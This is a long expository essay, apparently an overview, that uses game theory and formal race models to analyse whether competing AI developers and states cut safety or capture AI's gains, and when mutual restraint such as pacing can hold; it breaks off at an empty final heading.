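# Competition and self-interest in AI development: will the gains be used selfishly, and can rivals hold back?

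## The argument and the terms it uses

The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Writers on AI policy have two old worries about this. One is capture: the benefits or power from an AI capability may go mainly to those who control it. The other is a race, a contest in which being ahead brings a reward large enough to make speed worth some safety. Many people join the two worries into a single argument:

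1. Advanced AI gives large advantages to those who control it.
2. They will use it for their own ends.
3. Fear of losing the advantage to a rival makes each developer cut safety work or deploy AI in harmful ways.
4. No developer can end this by stopping alone, since the others would carry on.

### What each step needs

Control of AI is worth a great deal only if the leader holds something that others cannot quickly copy. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a military advantage of this kind. If AI systems come to do much of the work of building more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), a country that gets there a few months early could be many generations of technology ahead by the time its rivals arrive, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. Companies have smaller advantages, such as patents, trade secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and first pick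 of scarce researchers and hardware. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list these in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, along with the advantages of coming second, such as copying the leader's research and waiting until the regulations are clear. They concede that being first in AI may bring no advantage, and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

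The claim that owners will use AI for their own ends is about constraints as well as motives, because even a selfish company shares its gains if competitors force its prices down. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom uses the term "political problem" for the challenge of getting the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. He distinguishes this from the "control problem" of building systems that do what their designers intend. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, as a worst case. They do not believe companies are actually like this, and they warn that treating them this way can make them so.

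Rivalry makes a developer less careful only if safety takes time or reduces performance, and rivals are close enough for the loss to matter. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper, doubted that safety always has these effects. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reproduces comments in which he suggested that a company might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest if customers rewarded it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

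Whether a developer can stop alone depends on the size of its lead. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system is working. A developer a year ahead could spend six months on this and stay ahead, but one only two weeks ahead would lose its lead, possibly to someone less careful. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go on without safeguards. This does not rule out developers stopping together.

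### Capture without a race, and a race without capture

A company or government with a secure lead could keep nearly all the gains from AI and take as long as it liked on safety. The first two steps would then hold, but the last two would not. Askell and colleagues note that in a continuing contest, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

Developers may also race hard while competition passes most of the gains to their customers, as in a price war. Even a developer that wants only the public good has a reason to race if it thinks its rivals are reckless. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a company might release a system that it considers worse than no system at all because it expects a rival's system to be even worse.

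*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes two people who describe different motives for racing, greed and fear, which are easily confused. The psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness", which makes sense only for someone who expects an outsized share of the benefits. Elon Musk said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. A policy that spreads the gains would weaken the greed, but the fear would remain as long as falling behind still meant ruin.

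Some policies reduce the risk of capture but increase the risk of racing. Bostrom argues that if developers publish their code and methods, more of them will stay close to the leader. A small group is then less likely to monopolise the benefits, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But the leader also loses the lead it would need to pause, or to accept a safer but slower system, without being overtaken.

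### Two companies, two games

Suppose that companies A and B are each about to release a similar AI model. Each can be careful and test for some months longer, or it can rush. A bad release may hurt people who bought nothing from either company. Economists call such a harm an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the cars' occupants. A company tends to spend too little on preventing such harm, even when it has no rival.

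Rivalry adds a second problem. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to the companies, with A's payoff first. They don't include the public's losses.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. So A does better to rush whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both were careful. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, and their choices form an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

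Now suppose a company that rushes alone runs a real risk of a disaster that would hurt it too. Rushing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, and everything else stays the same.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful. If B rushes, A still prefers to rush, because being the only careful company is worth 0. So there are two equilibria, a good one where both are careful and a bad one where both rush, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each is tempted to settle for a hare.

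Both games are collective action problems as Askell and colleagues define them, because everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that defecting is in its own interest, given what it expects the others to do. Only the prisoner's dilemma meets the stricter definition they trace to Jon Elster and Thomas Schelling, which requires that defecting be in each party's interest whatever the others do.

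Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* to A in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is always one point more, so even complete trust in B would not make A careful. In the stag hunt, rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so A should be careful whenever *p* is above one half.

The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, it may be enough for each company to show the other that it is being careful, through open testing or verification (methods by which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement). In a prisoner's dilemma that the companies play only once, openness alone achieves nothing, because a company that knows its rival is being careful still gains by rushing. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of half a point for rushing is too small, because rushing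 still brings 3.5 against 3 if the rival is careful and 0.5 against 0 if the rival rushes. Any fine above one point makes care the better choice in both cases. The half-point fine does help in the stag hunt, where it lowers the trust that A needs from one half to one quarter. Askell and colleagues make the general point that any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

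It therefore matters which game AI developers are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue in effect that rushing ahead alone is worth much less than it seems. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give a decisive military advantage, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy at home. A state that puts its survival first should weigh those dangers against that advantage.

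The players, though, act on the payoffs they believe in. Suppose A fears a disaster and values rushing alone at 2, while B thinks the danger is exaggerated and values it at 4. B will rush whatever A does. A can foresee this, and its best reply is to rush as well, so one optimist is enough to spoil the outcome for both. Shulman and Armstrong expected something like this when they wrote that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

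Real developers have more than two options, since they can be careful to different degrees. They can also neglect safety without meaning to, and each sees only part of what the others do. They interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because a company can reward good conduct and punish bad. For that reason, Askell and colleagues think one-off games like these are more likely to understate the prospects for cooperation than to overstate them.

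### Where the idea came from

The dispute about whether anyone can hold back is older than the present industry. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) describes writers who wanted regulation to slow the advance towards machine intelligence, and opponents who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Two years later Shulman and Armstrong gave the argument its modern form. They argued that the risk of an AI disaster would fall on all of humanity while the benefits of being first would be concentrated, "creating a collective action problem" wherever speed and safety conflicted. The first formal model followed in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then brought the "race dynamic" to a wide readership. It gave separate answers to racing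 and to capture, and proposed a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers and entrepreneurs at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. One of the 23 principles, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." It includes no means of enforcement. The computer scientist Susan Craw told Conn that it would be difficult to police, except by people accepting it.

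Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) pointed out in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could itself do harm. They assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. In the stag hunt, a government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing will lower its estimate of *p*, and may start to race for that reason alone.

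In 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, turned the discussion to companies and asked what would make cooperation easier. Their answer restates the payoff table in words. Companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other more, gain more from all being careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by rushing alone, and lose more if everyone rushes. Cooperation in their sense lets companies compete on everything except the level of safety.

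The argument has since moved back towards states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States races, it could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of the technology. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but fear it might start if the narrative of a race takes hold.

### The actors in December 2026

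Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading frontier companies, those that develop the most capable models of their time. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and says the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. China's best-known developers include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The investor Tunguz listed their Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models among the main releases of July 2026 that were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap is shorter than Wang's, but it compares open models with closed ones, while his compares Chinese laboratories with American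 ones. The Trump administration says it wants to win the race and remove regulation in its way, yet it has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. In September, CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reported that the two governments were also exploring ways to manage the risks. Calls for a joint slowdown reached Washington that autumn.

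### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. The tables above prove that two sensible companies can both rush when neither wants that result, but no table can establish whether Anthropic and OpenAI value rushing alone at 4 or at 2. Brundage thought the early race model was too simple to fit reality well, and useful mainly for examining assumptions and prompting richer models. Experiments can test how people, or AI agents, behave once the payoffs are fixed. They are good at isolating causes because the experimenter can change one feature at a time, such as the size of a penalty, but they are a much weaker guide to how a company board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

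Historical cases involve real stakes, but their circumstances never quite match those of AI development. Shulman and Armstrong give the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and their calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable. Leaders therefore never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of global catastrophe to get a decisive weapon, so we can learn little from the nuclear record about how leaders would choose now.

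Observing today's companies and governments avoids the problem of analogy, but it is seldom clear why they act as they do. A company that shortens its testing may fear a rival, or may have decided that the tests were not worth the time. The two worries also require different evidence. Prices, profits and access to the best models are relevant to capture, while evidence of racing has to come from changes in safety work or release dates as rivals get closer.

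Insiders can describe motives directly, which matters because the third step of the argument is a claim about fear. But they also have their own interests, and an executive who blames competition for a hasty release is giving evidence but also making an excuse. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from the American technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

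## Models of a one-off race and why rivals cut safety

The payoffs in the two tables above were assumptions. A formal model of a race derives them from more basic assumptions about what decides the winner, what the winner gets, and how each developer's precautions affect the chance of a disaster. In the models below, the race happens only once, so a developer decides how careful to be and cannot choose again after seeing the result.

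### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues circulated their model in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish building their AIs.

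A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have enmity in this sense without hating its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies a similar model to companies, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first may bring only a small advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firm cares about.

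The last parameter, *μ*, measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and a team gains one point by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is 10, teams can differ in capability by up to ten points. If *μ* is one half, they can differ by at most half a point, so the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping its precautions while the other stays fully safe.

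Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. Putting a few values into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
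| Two teams, *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These results show that the danger falls when skill matters more and when enmity is lower, and here it rises with the number of teams. They are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *μ* or *e*.

In the simplest case, everyone knows everything. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 1. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.3, the runner-up would have to abandon safety completely, which gains it nothing. If the leader chooses anything higher, the runner-up does better by undercutting it. So the leader chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, because the runner-up now has something to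 lose from a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close, however capable they both are. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

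Two of these results have exceptions within the model. If enmity and *μ* are both low, open information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

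### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.1, on a scale where going from no safety to full safety lowers performance by 1. It wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 62% if *m* is 5, and 99% if *m* is 50.

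Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. The effect of sharing information also depends on *m*. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was lower. The warning about knowing too much therefore applies to races in which small leads decide the result, perhaps late in a project when the remaining steps are clear, and is a poor argument for secrecy at an early stage.

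In a variant of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk, as they would if both sides ran risky tests during the race. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post that removes unrealistic assumptions from a simple two-player race, gives a rule for when a developer should take an extra precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if the proportional rise in the developer's chance of a safe result is larger than the proportional fall in its chance of winning times the share of value it would lose if its rival won instead. For example, a test might raise the chance of a safe result from 80% to 88%, a rise of one tenth, while the delay cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 47%, a fall of about one sixteenth. The test is then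 worth running even for a developer that would lose everything if its rival won. If the delay cut the chance of winning to 40%, a fall of one fifth, the test would be worthwhile only if the developer would lose less than half the value of winning if its rival won instead.

### Whether more rivals mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

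A year earlier, one of the three had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that a single developer is safest, two rivals are the most dangerous, and each further rival makes the race safer. The players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. With many rivals, a slightly more powerful technology is less likely to decide who wins, but each player would still lose just as much in a catastrophe, so players have less reason to loosen restrictions. In an example where the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the lowest equilibrium risk of catastrophe is about 7% with two players and under 5% with five.

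Among other differences between the two models, Polborn's players lose nothing directly by loosening restrictions, while the firms in the later paper have to divide a budget. Neither result is a general law, so anyone who claims that more AI companies must mean more danger needs a reason to prefer one model to the other.

Polborn's model also extends the earlier point that one optimist can spoil the outcome, because the chance of catastrophe in the model depends only on the least restrained player. Anyone more careful than that player gives up power without making the world safer, so all players end up with the same restrictions. The player who most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions are.

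In the 2026 paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded market it also makes AGI less safe, but in a market with few firms it can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous if only a few firms are competing. According to an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also help, even though it would add a competitor, by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more cautious.

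Merging projects within one country may help less if the main rival is abroad. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that if the United States merged its projects to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time might be politically harder, even with a larger lead. China might also try harder to steal the technology. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports mergers that reduce the number of competitors in the whole race, which a merger of American companies would do only in part.

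### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, the expected value is negative because the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

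An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose a rival is going to race anyway, with a 20% chance of a disaster worth −100 to everyone. A company that stays out expects −20. Suppose entering doesn't change the chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, gives the company an even chance of a prize worth 30. Entering is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 − 20 = −8. The company expects to lose by racing, but less than if it stayed out. Its rival can make the same calculation, so they both race and expect −8 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if nobody raced.

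Whether trust alone could keep them from racing depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 30, a company racing alone would expect 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4, which is better than 0, so each is tempted to race even if the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 20, racing alone would be worth −4, so neither would want to start, but each would still join a race that the other had begun, since −12 is better than −20. This is a stag hunt, and mutual assurance could be enough to prevent a race. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the prize falls below 25.

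The result also depends on the assumption that entering adds no danger. If a second racer makes both sides hurry, the chance of disaster rises, and above about 30% the company does better by staying out. A developer may be mistaken in believing that the race will be just as dangerous without it.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Rules that bind every firm would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But other motives, such as wanting rules that burden smaller competitors, would lead to the same behaviour, so these calls for regulation are weak evidence that firms face this pressure.

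### When waiting protects nobody

An investor who is considering an expensive and irreversible project often does well to wait. Waiting brings information, and anyone who has not yet invested cannot lose money on a failure. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared disaster removes this advantage. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, compares two players at the moment when one of them could deploy AGI:

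- the leader, who deploys, expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- the follower, who does not, expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of the technology, *S* is the share of it that goes to the follower, *π* is the probability that the system is safe, *D* is the loss each player suffers in a disaster, and *I* is the cost of deploying. The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the choice.

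Suppose that *π* is 0.8, *D* is 100, *I* is 4 and the winner takes everything (*S* = 0). Leading beats following whenever *V* is above 5, but deploying is better than nobody deploying only if *V* is above 30. If *V* is between 5 and 30, a player deploys although it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If *D* rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 5 and the second rises to 255. The larger disaster doesn't make anyone race harder, but it widens the range of *V* in which players deploy at an expected loss.

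Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrained from a first strike could expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it was to strike first. In the AGI race, holding back does not prevent the disaster, because the rival's system can cause it too.

The argument depends on what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. If there is instead an even chance that the rival also holds back and nobody deploys, the average loss from waiting falls from 20 to 10, and deploying beats waiting only if *V* is above 17.5. With *D* at 1,000, the threshold rises to 130. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once there is some chance that the rival will also hold back. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable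 if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the study describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. Algebra cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how the rival is likely to behave.

A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of a safe result. If a company puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium in the example is 10, which exceeds the deployment cost of 4. The company would therefore go first even if the technology were worth nothing. If both players think they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, but fear of disaster makes both of them hurry.

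### If safety costs little speed

All these models include a trade-off between safety and speed or power. Rendall and colleagues state as fact that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. Brundage's doubt about the trade-off is most convincing for everyday products, where a company that stops its software from inventing facts or deleting files may sell more and have more to spend on research.

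Suppose customers pay enough for reliability that a team recovers half the speed it loses to safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each point of safety then takes only half a point off a team's score, which has the same effect as doubling *μ*. For two teams with an enmity of 1, going from *μ* = 2 to *μ* = 4 cuts the risk from 33% to 8% if they know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% if they know each other's. If customers paid enough for teams to recover all the lost speed, every team would choose complete safety, regardless of the number of teams, their enmity or what they know.

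*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, supports part of this. It argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this spending is hard to separate from work on product quality. But it also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. One would expect this if customers reward only what they notice. A buyer can tell within a week whether a coding assistant works, but not whether the next model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The race models are therefore more convincing for rare disasters of this kind than for problems that customers notice.

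### If second place is worth having

Tan's result weakens quickly as the follower's share grows. If the follower gets half the value, nobody gains by going first, and the suicide region disappears. A smaller share can also eliminate it. In the example with *D* at 100, a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if *V* were above 55, and the players have the same threshold when the follower gets about 45%.

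The size of the prize may matter less than how much a lead improves the chance of winning it. In Polborn's two-player example, the 7% risk applies when a technology 10% stronger than its rival wins about 57% of the time. If the same lead wins about 95% of the time, the risk rises to 42%, even though the prize is still only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. If a small lead is decisive enough, the players drop every restriction, however small the prize.

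*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the upside of racing may be smaller than people suppose, and that racing makes a state's opponent more likely to race too. The first objection would matter even in a one-off game, but the second matters only if the opponent can see what the state is doing and react.

### If developers can respond to each other

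In Polborn's model, dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium when the players choose at the same time, because no player can make the world safer by being careful alone. If they move in turn, only the safest equilibrium remains, because the first player can be careful knowing that the others will see it and have reason to do the same. Even that equilibrium may carry a high risk if the contest is decisive.

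Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. An announcement the firm could quietly abandon would not have this effect.

A developer that is behind may also choose to wait. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A race that lasts for years also allows time for bargains. In the one in *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

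### If developers misjudge their rivals or the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of a state that misjudged its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. This shows that a false belief about being behind can drive a race, but it is evidence about the number of weapons, not about cutting safety. It is also one of four cases chosen to illustrate the model.

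States can also misjudge how decisive a race is. If hype about rapid and certain progress convinces a government that a tiny lead will decide the race, it has a reason to cut safety even if luck will play a large part. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against this for AI.

The danger itself may be the hardest thing to judge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its exact chance of disaster, which no real developer can do. Polborn recalls that an early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the calculated energy because the designers had treated one ingredient of the fuel as nearly inert.

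Suppose the company deciding whether to enter the race puts the chance of disaster at 5% when the true figure is 20%. It values entering at 0.5 × 0.95 × 30 − 5 = 9.25, so it races because it expects to gain. From outside it looks like a company that knows the true risk and feels trapped, but the two would respond differently to an offer of a joint halt. The trapped company should accept if it can be sure that its rival will comply, since halting is worth 0 and racing is worth −8. The optimistic company sees no reason to give up an expected 9.25. If it learned the true risk, it would want the agreement too, though it would still race if its rival did.

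## Models of continuing rivalry and when restraint can hold

Real developers can change their plans from month to month. A company that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too, and the rival knows this. Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They study pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

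### Two companies and a safety threshold

In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing flat out). Its capability is its total progress to date. Safety, meaning the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither company can change. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold that safety has reached. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) may grow as the company gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

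Until then, a company's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *a* is larger than *b*, so both companies earn more if both advance equally. They leave out the cost of development and count only the companies' own lost profits as losses.

Suppose that *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, with time in years. The hazard is a constant *h* above the threshold, and the companies start level with each other and exactly on it. If they pace together at the speed of safety, their profits grow by *g*(*a* − *b*), or 5% a year, without danger. At a discount rate *r* of 25% a year, those profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 1/0.20, or 5 times the companies' starting annual profit. If they race together, profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard lowers the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would.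 Racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*) = 1/(0.15 + *h*) times the starting annual profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 5.9 | Only racing |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.10 | 5 | 4 | Either |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

The two middle columns compare joint outcomes, so they show what the companies would choose if they could sign a binding contract. Without one, the outcome depends on whether either company could gain by breaking away.

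Suppose both companies are pacing and company A considers racing. Racing guarantees A at least the value of both racing, so A will race if that value is above 5. If the value is below 5, A can gain only from a head start, and it gets none if B notices immediately and races too. Pacing can therefore last if *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is 0.05 here.

Now suppose B will race whatever happens, and A has a small lead. If A drops to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − *g*)*a*, or 15 percentage points of growth a year, so it benefits from slowing down only if *h* is above 0.15. If both slow down, each gives up only 5 points, because it also suffers less from the other's progress.

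At hazards between 0.05 and 0.15, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 0.10, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In an example with different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising company race.

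Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and at a hazard of 0.10 only pacing would last. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the hazard rises as companies get further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes late in the race. The range in which both outcomes are possible is (1 − *g*)*b* wide, so it is widest when much of each company's progress comes at the other's expense.

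Pacing also has to begin early enough, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause and a paused company gives up growth. In the example, with a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched companies that had already passed the threshold would do better to wait for safety to catch up if that took less than about 1.8 years, and to keep racing if it took longer.

In these results, if each company can see what the other is doing and respond at once, pacing can last whenever both prefer it to racing, so they are never stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. But a low hazard makes racing more profitable for both, even if a disaster would do enormous harm to other people. Neither company would then want an agreement to hold back, so the option of making one would not help the public.

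### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies' in-house models are often more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that new capabilities become visible, earn money and create danger only after a fixed lag. A company that has promised to pace can then race unseen until the lag ends, and its rival can never erase the resulting lead.

In the example with a hazard of 0.10, pacing can hold with a lag of up to about 3.1 years. At a hazard of 0.06, it can hold only if the lag is no more than about six months. With a hazard of 0.06 and a lag of a year, both companies would prefer pacing, which is worth 5, to racing, which is worth 4.8. But each would gain by secretly racing, so secrecy makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 0.15, pacing can hold however long the lag is.

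Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with employee-like access). If unreleased models can themselves cause a disaster, secret racing would be somewhat less tempting than these figures suggest, because the cheating company would run that risk before it earned any of the profit.

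### How close the finish is

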